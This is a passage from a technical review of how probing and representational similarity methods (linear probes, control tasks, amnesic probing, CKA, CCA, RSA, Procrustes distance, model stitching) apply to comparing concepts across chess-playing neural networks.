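*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* also mentions an experiment by Litman on a single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) in the smallest Maia-3 model. The head appears to suppress aimless knight moves. This finding is about how a component affects the choice of move, which a probe doesn't measure.

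### One set of probes for several networks

No published study appears to run the same probes, concepts and positions on chess networks from different projects. Karvonen comes closest, with two networks of his own. A good first pair to compare would be the two Leela networks in *Chessformer*'s tournament, a convolutional network with 195 million weights and a transformer with 191 million. Using only their policy heads, they scored 2096 and 2374 respectively, so a difference in their probe scores could come from playing strength as well as design.

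For now, the best candidate for a comparison across studies is whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, which researchers have probed for in AlphaZero, in T30 and twice in Maia-2. Accuracy on a balanced set of positions converts easily to the scale used for AlphaZero (96% becomes 0.92), but the F1 score that Tang and colleagues used on an unbalanced set does not. Concept names can also mislead. Jiao and colleagues define the bishop pair as exactly two bishops, even if both are on squares of the same colour.

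The ratings in the table are on different scales. The 2299 rating comes from an engine tournament, while Lomasov and colleagues give the same transformer 2750 without naming the scale. Maia-2's settings are human Lichess ratings. The last column lists the cells that can reasonably be compared with another row.

| Network and study | Training source | Strength | Probe and score | Positions | Concepts | Comparable cells |
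|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues | Self-play | Measured only against its own checkpoints | Sparse linear, whole layer; r² or rescaled accuracy | 100,000 for training, human games | 209, computed | Training source and four concepts, with T30 |
| Leela T30, Hammersborg and Strümke | Self-play | Not measured | Sparse linear, looser penalty; rescaled accuracy | Not stated | 8, computed | Training source and four concepts, with AlphaZero |
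| NNUE, Pálsson and Björnsson | Engine evaluations | No rating without search | Ridge, input and first layer; r² | 100,000, Leela dataset | 8 Stockfish terms | Concepts, loosely, with AlphaZero |
| 270M transformer, Lomasov and colleagues | Stockfish 16 evaluations | 2299, engine tournament | Three probes, two on one token; accuracy | Up to 1,500 standard and 240 Chess960 | 6, labelled by experts | Training source, loosely, with NNUE |
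| Two transcript models, Karvonen | Human games | About 1270 and 1400 | Linear; accuracy | 10,000 games for training | Contents of squares, player's skill | All cells, between the two models |
| Maia-2, Tang and colleagues | Human games | Imitates ratings from below 1100 to above 2000 | Sparse linear or logistic; r² or F1 | 500,000, human games | Stockfish scores and simple facts | Queen capture and Stockfish's total, with AlphaZero |
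| Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues | Human games | As above | Sparse logistic, average of tokens; accuracy | Up to 10,000 per concept, human games | 172, computed | Network, with the row above; queen capture, with AlphaZero and T30 |

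## Could the agreement come from the probe or the data rather than the networks?

A probe score depends on the network, the positions, the labels and the probe itself. AlphaZero and Leela's T30 get similar scores for "the player is in check", but this may reflect what the two studies shared rather than what the networks learned. Both networks receive the pieces as grids of zeros and ones and carry that input forward through skip connections, and both sets of labels come from programs that read the board. If these shared features determine most of the score, almost any network of this design would reproduce it, and the replication has only repeated an artefact.

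A probe can also understate the agreement between two networks. They can contain the same information and get different scores because one of them stores it in a form that the probe handles badly.

### Concepts that the board gives away

Some concepts scored high in AlphaZero at every layer and checkpoint, and also on the raw input. McGrath and colleagues suggest that either a linear probe can read these concepts directly from the board, or the concepts take so few values that there is little to predict. Two networks will agree on such concepts whatever they have learned, so the AlphaZero study compared its scores with those for the raw input and an untrained network.

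Comparing against an untrained network can matter even for concepts that sound difficult. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* includes probes that predict the squares of future moves. On a network with random weights, these probes were notably more accurate for the first two moves than for later ones, possibly because of common patterns in the positions. A good score for the first move is therefore weaker evidence of look-ahead than an equally good score for the fifth.

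The raw-input comparison should also be as strong as possible. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen a set of test questions, requires a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. A sparse linear probe on the chess board is often weaker than the best classifier of raw board inputs, because the sparsity penalty can stop it from counting pieces. For the Maia-2 concepts about attacked pieces, a better comparison would be the rule that checks whether an enemy piece stands on the square, and only accuracy above that rule's should be credited to the network.

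### Concepts that go together

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept in the sample. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't distinguish a concept from such a confounder. Testing on new positions doesn't help, since they come from the same kind of games, where the confounder still accompanies the concept.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe can separate positions perfectly by a concept even when its output also depends on another attribute. Let T be the concept and N the other attribute, each either 0 or 1. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe outputs at least 1 for every position with the concept and at most 0.5 for every position without it, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. But only the second probe's output changes when N changes and T stays the same.

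Klein tested this on two language models. In one experiment, probes learned to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using training data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. For one model, the best probe was nearly perfect, and 65 probes were statistically as good. Klein then used another language model to change only the gender of the person described. This moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe.

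The cause was mainly the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they liked the product or not. But when Klein selected training reviews so that self-reference correlated with negative opinions, the probes for negative opinion came to depend on self-reference. Without this correlation in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

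Switching to another chess network does not remove a confounder in the data. In human games, the side with more pieces usually also has more squares to move to. Mobility probes trained on these games may therefore partly measure material in both AlphaZero and Maia-2, and the two scores could match because of this correlation in the games.

A researcher could instead choose training positions where the two concepts are unrelated, or test the probe on positions where they conflict, such as those where the side with fewer pieces has more mobility. Klein found that choosing probes by their accuracy on conflicting cases reduced the unwanted dependence wherever it was substantial, with little loss of overall accuracy. Such tests are fairly easy to run in chess, because a program can recompute every concept after someone moves or removes a piece.

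The rules of chess limit this, however, because some edits to a position necessarily change two concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of the line of attack means that the opponent can no longer capture it, but it also puts the king in check.

### Probes that learn the concept themselves

A powerful probe can learn to compute a concept that the network never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this risk. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

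Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed. If "cat" happens to get "verb", it is a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on new sentences, but only by recognising the word and remembering its label, since the labels have nothing to do with grammar. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

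A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on real parts of speech.

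The random targets in the AlphaZero study can't reveal whether a probe is too powerful, because each position gets its own random number and there is no rule to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without distinguishing labels that follow a memorisable rule from labels that don't.

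A chess control task has to base its labels on something that recurs from position to position. For instance, a researcher could give each combination of the two kings' squares a fixed random label. There are 3,612 legal combinations, and a linear probe on the raw board has only 128 weights for the kings, so it couldn't memorise every label, though a large neural probe might.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests another control. Its probes predict whether a language model's activations at a given reasoning step will lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. A chess version could shuffle mate-threat labels among positions with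 the same number of pieces. If a probe still does well on the shuffled labels, part of its original score came from recognising the phase of the game.

Layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the part-of-speech task and the control task. An untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points. By accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

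*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity as a measure because a network's activations may help with the random task as well. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which made it look unselective, although other tests indicated the opposite. A chess network that preserves the exact location of every piece would likewise make memorisation easier, which would lower its selectivity. I would therefore trust selectivity more for choosing between probes on one network than for ranking two networks.

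### When a shared concept looks different

When two networks falsely appear to disagree, the cause is often a probe that is too weak. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known example. Li and colleagues tried to read the board from a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Their linear probes made many errors, but small neural probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Other researchers later succeeded with linear probes. Anyone who had used a linear probe on one Othello network and a neural probe on another could have reported a difference that came from the probes, not the networks.

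The labels can cause the same trouble. AlphaZero receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move. Suppose a researcher labels each position with White's material minus Black's. The label is then the player's own material minus the opponent's when White is to move, and the negative of that when Black is to move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't flip the sign of the material difference depending on whose turn it is. If each side is to move equally often, the probe could score close to zero even though the network stores the difference perfectly. A probe on a network that is always given the board from White's side could score close to 1 on the same labels.

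Compression is a further cause, as Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on chess positions written as 768 zeros and ones. The narrow layer had 32 activations, and the reconstruction was 99.7% accurate.

During training, they probed for whether White has a queen and whether a white queen stands on its starting square. At the narrow layer, which has 32 activations, the linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. At the reconstructed board, accuracy kept rising or stayed at 100%. The network computes the reconstruction entirely from those 32 activations, so they must still have contained the information when the linear probe's accuracy began to fall. A neural probe followed the true trend much better.

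AlphaZero's late drops could likewise come from a more compact code, but the autoencoder is an artificial case and does not show that they do.

Using several probes helps only if they fail in different ways. Lomasov and colleagues found that concepts faded with depth for all three of their probes. A quirk of one probe is therefore a less likely explanation, but all three have an L1 penalty and learn from the same few labelled positions. If the deeper layers spread a concept over more activations, all three scores could fall together.

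### Removing a concept from the activations

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that a high probe score also doesn't show how much the concept shapes the activations, and proposes reconstructing the activations from a set of known features instead.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a piece of information by deleting it. They train a linear probe on the activations, remove the directions it relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. Then they check whether the network performs worse at its own task.

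Deleting any directions can hurt the network's performance, so the method has two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If performance drops as much, there is no evidence that the network used the concept. The second gives the network the true labels for the concept and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, the missing concept accounts for the loss.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet after they deleted this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. So the information was easy to decode but apparently not needed from that layer onwards. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of deletion.

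Their results for other properties are less secure. To remove grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 directions from activations that have only 768 numbers per word. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that deleting random directions lowered word-prediction accuracy further than the targeted deletion did, to 4.7% rather than 8.7%. They then tried a gentler method that removes only 41 directions, one per category. With this method, the targeted deletion lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while the random one left it at 94.0%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop of 87 points suggested.

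The method would probably have the same problem in chess, because concepts such as material and mobility overlap and a blunt deletion would remove both. Random directions are also a useful comparison. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) pushes a chess network's activations in the direction of a concept and compares the share of puzzles the network solves with the share it solves when pushed in 50 random directions. It chooses the strength of the push using half of the puzzles and measures the effect on the other half, so a lucky choice of strength can't produce the result.

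The result also depends on which output an experiment records. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a simple network that always gives the same answer, even though the correct answer can be recovered exactly from the score it assigns to the rejected one. Similarly, a chess network might choose the same move with and without a mate threat but give the alternatives different probabilities, which an experiment that recorded only the chosen move would miss.

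### Training Stockfish's network without a concept

In chess, we can measure how much a concept matters more directly, by the games a network loses without it. Pálsson and Björnsson trained Stockfish 15.1's network on the full dataset, and then trained further networks on datasets that left out every position with a particular concept, such as "queen advantage", where only one side has a queen. Each removal shrank the dataset by less than 14%.

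Each handicapped network then played 9,000 games against the full one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Concept missing from training | Score against the full network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Bishops of opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
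| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers invented the last concept to be one that should not matter, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero. The order of the others largely agrees with chess literature. The network that had never seen a queen advantage also valued the queen about half a pawn lower, and the one without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop.

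Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the full network, using a million positions from Lichess. Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo by about twice as much as losing the knight pair. Based on probe accuracy alone, the two would have seemed about equally important.

Probe accuracy on the handicapped networks dropped notably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair, but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. So a network that had never seen one side with a knight pair advantage gave about the same probe accuracy as one that had. This matters for replication, since two networks can evidently agree on a concept even when only one of them has seen examples of it. Presumably this happens because piece counts remain easy to recover from the activations.

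Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy on the full network had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss, and the neural probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.73. The drop in accuracy between the full and the handicapped network correlated more strongly with the Elo loss, at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural one. Pálsson and Björnsson recommend using a neural probe and measuring this drop where retraining is possible.

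Six concepts are very few for such a comparison. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.69 would run from about −0.3 to 0.96, and for 0.92 from about 0.4 to 0.99. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five. With the linear probe's accuracy on the full network, the average error was 9.6 points, only slightly better than the roughly 10.2 from ignoring the probe and always guessing the average of the other five losses. The neural probe with retraining reduced the error to 3.7.

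However, that better result is partly due to the method, because the Elo loss and the drop in probe accuracy both come from the same retrained network. If one training run happened to go badly, both could increase. The margins in the table account for chance in the games but not for differences between training runs. The researchers also acknowledge that removing a concept's positions may remove other useful lessons. Finally, these results all come from one small network paired with a powerful search, which may make up for some of what the network lacks.

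Pálsson and Björnsson also report that an untrained network was not a helpful baseline. Subtracting its scores slightly lowered the correlation with Elo loss for every probe. This is a reason not to use the baseline to rank concepts by importance, but it remains useful for its original purpose of showing how much of a score comes from training.

### How well the chess studies are protected

The table lists the main safeguards in each study and an alternative explanation that they leave open.

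| Study | Safeguards | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues | Random targets, raw input, untrained network, second training run | Concepts that go together in human games |
| Leela T30, Hammersborg and Strümke | Random labels | Board information that reaches every layer without training |
| NNUE, Pálsson and Björnsson's 2023 study | Raw input | An input too large for the probe to learn from |
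| NNUE, Pálsson and Björnsson's 2024 study | Untrained network, three kinds of probe, retraining without the concept | Other knowledge lost along with the concept |
| Transcript models, Karvonen | Untrained networks, deleting a piece from the activations | Side effects of the deletion on other pieces |
| 270M transformer, Lomasov and colleagues | Three kinds of probe, Chess960 positions | Themes that the chosen move gives away |
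| Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues | Probes transferred between rating settings, random features | Whether the square is occupied |

Karvonen's finding that the networks track the board is the hardest to attribute to the probe or the data, because both the untrained baseline and the edits to the activations support it. The AlphaZero study provides good evidence that its probes aren't just reading concepts directly from the board, but much weaker evidence that they detect the intended concepts rather than correlated ones.

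T30 is the closest replication of AlphaZero and has the fewest safeguards. Among its eight concepts, the result for being in check is less likely to come from the probe rather than the network than the result for material advantage. Check depends on how an attacking piece, the king and the squares between them line up, which no weighted sum of piece locations can capture in general.

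## How can one measure whether two networks represent a concept in the same way?

Suppose the same type of probe detects check with 95% accuracy in two networks, and controls rule out an artefact. The information is then available in both networks, but they could still represent it differently. The probes could fail on different positions, or one network could store the concept in a form that the other's later layers couldn't use. To find out, researchers have to compare the networks' activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, catalogues more than thirty ways to do this.

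### Why the probes' weights don't line up

Comparing the weights of two probes is not a reliable test, because each weight belongs to a numbered activation and the numbering is arbitrary. If someone renumbered the 256 filters of a trained AlphaZero network the same way in every layer and rearranged the network's weights to match, it would play exactly as before. But a sparse probe for check might use filter 12 in the original and filter 200 in the renumbered copy, so the two probes' weights would not match. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose old knowledge when they learn new tasks, makes the general point that neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence.

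Two networks can differ by more than how their neurons are numbered. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, another network can get the same result by using XA and A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A. AlphaZero has less freedom because its ReLUs set negative numbers to zero, and a rotation changes which numbers are negative. Two training runs can still end up with different axes.

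For example, suppose a layer in network A has two activations, [c, u], where c is the concept and u is something unrelated. They are independent and each has a variance of 1. Network B rotates them by 45°, so its activations are (c + u)/√2 and (u − c)/√2. The probe for c in A has the weights (1, 0). In B, c equals the first activation minus the second, divided by √2, so the probe's weights are (0.71, −0.71). The cosine between two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is only 0.71, even though both probes recover c exactly.

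The cosine is even less useful in a real layer. In a layer with 16,384 activations, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Probes from two networks that differ only in how their activations are numbered can have a cosine just as close to zero. If the layers have different widths, the cosine can't be computed.

### Correlating grids of probe scores

The least demanding comparison uses only the probe scores. A researcher correlates two networks' what-when-where plots of the same concept cell by cell. With 20 layers and 12 checkpoints, this gives 240 pairs of scores. The result doesn't depend on how either network arranges its activations, as long as the probes can read them equally well.

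This would improve on the Leela study's comparison by eye, but a high correlation is easy to get. Scores for most of AlphaZero's concepts rise with depth and training, so the grid for mobility in one network may correlate well with the grid for king safety in the other. A better test is to compare each grid from the first network with every grid from the second and count how often the best match is the same concept. With eight concepts, random guessing would be right one time in eight.

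Correlation also ignores how high the scores are. If one network's scores run from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other's run from 0.3 to 0.9 in the same pattern, the correlation is 1. The average difference between matching cells would show this gap. Neither measure shows whether the two networks agree about a particular position, because each cell averages over thousands of positions.

### Representational similarity analysis

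Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares positions within each network first, so the two networks' activations don't have to be matched. The researcher measures the distance between the activations for every pair of positions (499,500 pairs for a thousand positions), which gives one table per network, and then correlates the two tables. Rotating, reflecting, renumbering or shifting the activations leaves the distances unchanged, and scaling them all by the same factor doesn't affect the correlation. The two layers can also have different widths.

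RSA is much less suited to finding a single shared concept. For example, two networks could have activations A = [c, 10u] and B = [c, 10v], where c is the concept and c, u and v are independent with a variance of 1. A probe can decode the concept perfectly from either network because c is the first activation in both. But the distances between inputs depend almost entirely on u in A and on v in B. If c, u and v have the same distribution, the correlation between the two networks' squared distances is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

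RSA can also find similarity that has nothing to do with learning. Two positions that differ by one pawn move probably have similar activations in any network, even an untrained one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) mentions a correction that uses regression to remove the effect of similarity between the inputs. In chess, a researcher could measure that similarity by counting the squares on which two positions differ.

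### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's activations and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly across positions. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual summary is the average correlation or the average squared correlation. Applying an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, to either network's activations leaves the result unchanged. When A and B share only c, the two correlations are 1 and 0, and the average square is 0.5.

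Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this tolerance gives the same result for all layers that have at least as many activations as there are examples, provided that the activations for the examples are linearly independent. An AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations, so with 10,000 positions CCA could give a perfect score to two sets of random numbers. One variant of CCA, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, and another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

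### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure that keeps information about scale. Let X be a table of A's activations, with one row per position and one column per activation, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same table for B. Then

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Apart from a constant that cancels, each entry of YᵀX is the covariance between one activation in A and one in B. The score runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it doesn't change if someone rotates, reflects, renumbers or shifts the activations, or scales them all equally, but it does change if they stretch some directions more than others. (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* prints the formula with extra squares in the denominator. With those, two identical networks would generally not score 1.)

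For the rotated copy, the four covariances between A and B are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, and their squares sum to 2. Each network's own covariance table has two ones on the diagonal, so its norm is √2. Linear CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1, even though the cosine between the probes was 0.71.

When the networks share only c, the single nonzero covariance between them is 1. Each network's own covariance matrix has 1 and 100 on the diagonal, with a norm of √10,001. Linear CKA is therefore 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, although the two probes for c are identical.

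It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, a high similarity score for layers that don't share the concept. Let A = [c, 10u] and B = [d, 10u], where d is unrelated to c and u. Linear CKA is now 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though B doesn't represent the concept at all. The overall similarity of two layers therefore doesn't determine whether they share a concept, or vice versa.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain why in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They prove that linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between the best linear probes on two networks, across targets that assign unrelated random values to the inputs. Hardly any such target resembles a chess concept. When a probe has CKA's weight penalty, its predictions for a random target depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance, which are u and v in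 the second example.

The same split occurs in trained networks. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks that predict the properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. A transformer and three networks of another design allowed similar readouts of information, but the transformer's CKA with the other three was below 0.4 at the final layers. Two of those three scored above 0.8 with each other.

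### Criticisms of CKA and the replies

Much of CKA's popularity comes from a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on how the correlations were summarized. On transformers, however, all the measures did better than chance, so CKA's advantage depends on the architecture.

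Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that CKA can easily be misleading. If two sets of activations for 10,000 positions are identical, and the activations for a single position in one set are then moved far away from the rest, CKA falls close to zero. Moving a whole group can have a similar effect. If a network pushed the activations for all positions with check further from those without, in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, the same probe would still separate the two groups and the network would play the same moves, but CKA could fall sharply. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have a much higher or lower CKA with little change in their behaviour. McGrath and colleagues capped AlphaZero's activations, which limits how far an outlier can go, but other networks may have no such cap.

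Noise can also hide similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when one of two otherwise identical sets of activations also contains strong irrelevant noise, CKA falls to a limit of order √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal and P is the number of inputs. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero even for networks that compute the same function.

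These results show that a low CKA does not prove that two networks work differently. They are a weaker objection to using CKA to measure overall geometry, which is what Kornblith and colleagues wanted it for. They argue that scale is informative because networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest directions of variation, and because training itself depends on scale. On this view, a similarity score should fall when most of one network's variance comes from something the other lacks.

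Gröger and colleagues show that similarity scores can be inflated, because the score for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of activations to examples. For independent noise with equal variance, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of activations and n is the number of positions. At AlphaZero's width and with 10,000 positions, this gives 0.62 for two unrelated networks. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still depends on the sample.

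Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by shuffling the positions in one network's table, so that the rows no longer correspond, and recomputing the score. They do this 200 times and find the threshold τ that at most about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. If s is 0.70 and τ is 0.62, the calibrated score is only 0.21. The results closely match those of a mathematical correction for CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), but shuffling works for other measures as well.

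Searching for the best-matching layers inflates the score further. Two networks with 20 layers each have 400 pairs of layers, and the highest of 400 scores will be high partly by luck. One can correct for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers at once, repeating the whole search, and calibrating the real maximum against the maxima from the shuffled data.

Researchers must still choose a measure after calibration. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found only a moderate correlation between results from linear CKA and from RSA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration affected CKA much more than measures based on nearest neighbours, which count how many of the ten positions closest to a given position in one network are also among the ten closest in the other. For unrelated networks and 10,000 positions, the expected overlap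 is only 0.1%, whatever the width of the layers.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance comes from the study of shapes. It rotates and reflects one network's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's, and measures what separates them afterwards:

distance = minimum over rotations and reflections R of ‖X − YR‖

The researcher first centres both tables and usually scales them to the same overall size. If one layer is narrower, they pad its table with columns of zeros. Like CKA, the distance is unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling. When both tables are scaled to a norm of 1, it ranges from 0 for identical shapes to √2 (about 1.41) for unrelated ones.

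*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) evaluated similarity measures by how well they tracked differences in networks' behaviour, and Procrustes distance did consistently well. This is partly because of how the measures treat variance. CKA in effect squares it, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. According to Davari and colleagues, the same study showed that deleting low-variance directions can substantially lower a probe's accuracy while barely changing CKA. CCA has the opposite weakness because it ignores variance.

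Harvey and colleagues prove that when the Procrustes distance between two networks' suitably normalised activations is small, the best linear probes on those networks agree closely on average. But a large distance doesn't show that the probes disagree. When networks A and B share only the concept c, the distance is close to its maximum. The baseline for Procrustes distance also depends on width and needs the same calibration as CKA.

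### Carrying a probe from one network to the other

Measures that compare whole layers can't isolate a concept, so a researcher interested in one concept should build the comparison around it. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target, training the best linear probe for it on each network, and comparing the two probes' predictions position by position. The simplest way to compare the predictions is to correlate them.

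Some of this correlation arises simply because both probes predict the same thing. If each reaches an r² of 0.75, which AlphaZero's probes exceeded for Stockfish's total score, their predictions must have a correlation of at least 0.5. The probes' errors are more informative. AlphaZero's probe made its worst errors on positions where White could take Black's queen. If a probe on a Leela network missed Stockfish's score by similar amounts on the same positions, the two networks would have in common something that Stockfish's formula leaves out. The researcher would also need to check the errors of a probe on the raw board, since some positions may be hard for any linear probe.

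A related method trains no concept probe on the second network at all. The researcher fits a linear map that predicts A's activations from B's, using positions without labels, and then applies A's probe to the output:

prediction = w·(My + m) + b

Here y is B's activations, M and m are the fitted map, and w and b are A's original probe. The map can undo any invertible linear difference between the networks, so the carried probe scores perfectly both on the rotated copy and on networks that share only c.

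*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a map between models to carry probes from a Pythia language model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. Across eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. With another pair of models, the paper transferred a direction that changes the language of the response, which suggests that such maps can preserve what a model uses, in addition to what a probe can read.

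A probe carried from network A to network B can succeed without any deep correspondence between the two. If the map between them is fitted by ordinary least squares, the carried probe makes the same predictions as a new linear probe trained on B to predict the output of A's probe. It therefore tests whether A's version of the concept can be read linearly from B's activations, and an easy concept will pass this test in almost any network. Fitting the same map from the raw board and from an untrained network shows how much of the success depends on what B has learned.

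*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) fits linear maps between the final layers of language models trained on Othello, to compare how models of different designs and sizes represent the game. This method compares whole layers, but it could test a single concept if a probe for the contents of one square were trained on one model and applied to another through the map.

### Model stitching

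Stitching tests whether one network, B, can use the activations of another, A. The researcher runs A up to some layer, converts its activations with a small layer called the stitch, and feeds the result into B's later layers. A and B stay fixed while the stitch is trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the result by the stitching penalty, which is the combined network's error minus B's error. In chess, the penalty could be the drop in the share of puzzles solved.

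For convolutional networks, the stitch is generally a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the activations on each square. Between two networks of AlphaZero's width, it has about 66,000 weights, compared with 268 million for a map between whole layers. It can undo any mixing of the 256 filters but can't move information between squares, so it has little capacity to compute chess concepts itself.

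Even so, successful stitching doesn't prove that the networks represent the same things. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed a late layer of one small image classifier into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitch finds unusual activations that happen to produce the right output. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched even clustered random noise into networks trained on images. Presumably the stitch learned to map each cluster to activations that the receiving network associates with one class. A chess study should therefore test the policy head as well as the value head, since a stitch into the last layers could produce the right value output by passing on a single number.

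The results of stitching depend heavily on how the researcher trains the stitch. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training it on the final output with direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the receiving layer's usual activations. Training on the final output could make a layer appear more similar to another layer than to itself. The paper favours direct matching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the later layers disregard. When A and B share only c, a stitch can reproduce just 1% of B's variance, but if B's later layers use only c, the stitch still gives them everything they need. The paper proposes training the stitch so that the activations in all the following layers, up to the last one before the output,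 match those of the receiving network.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simple safeguard, which is to stitch from a randomly initialised network and measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

The table shows how each measure handles the two examples.

| Measure | Differences it disregards | Rotated copy | Only c shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of probe weights | Overall scale of the weights | 0.71 | 1 |
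| Probe scores | Any that a new probe can undo | Equal | Equal |
| RSA, squared distances | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.0001 |
| CCA, average square | Any invertible linear change | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.0001 |
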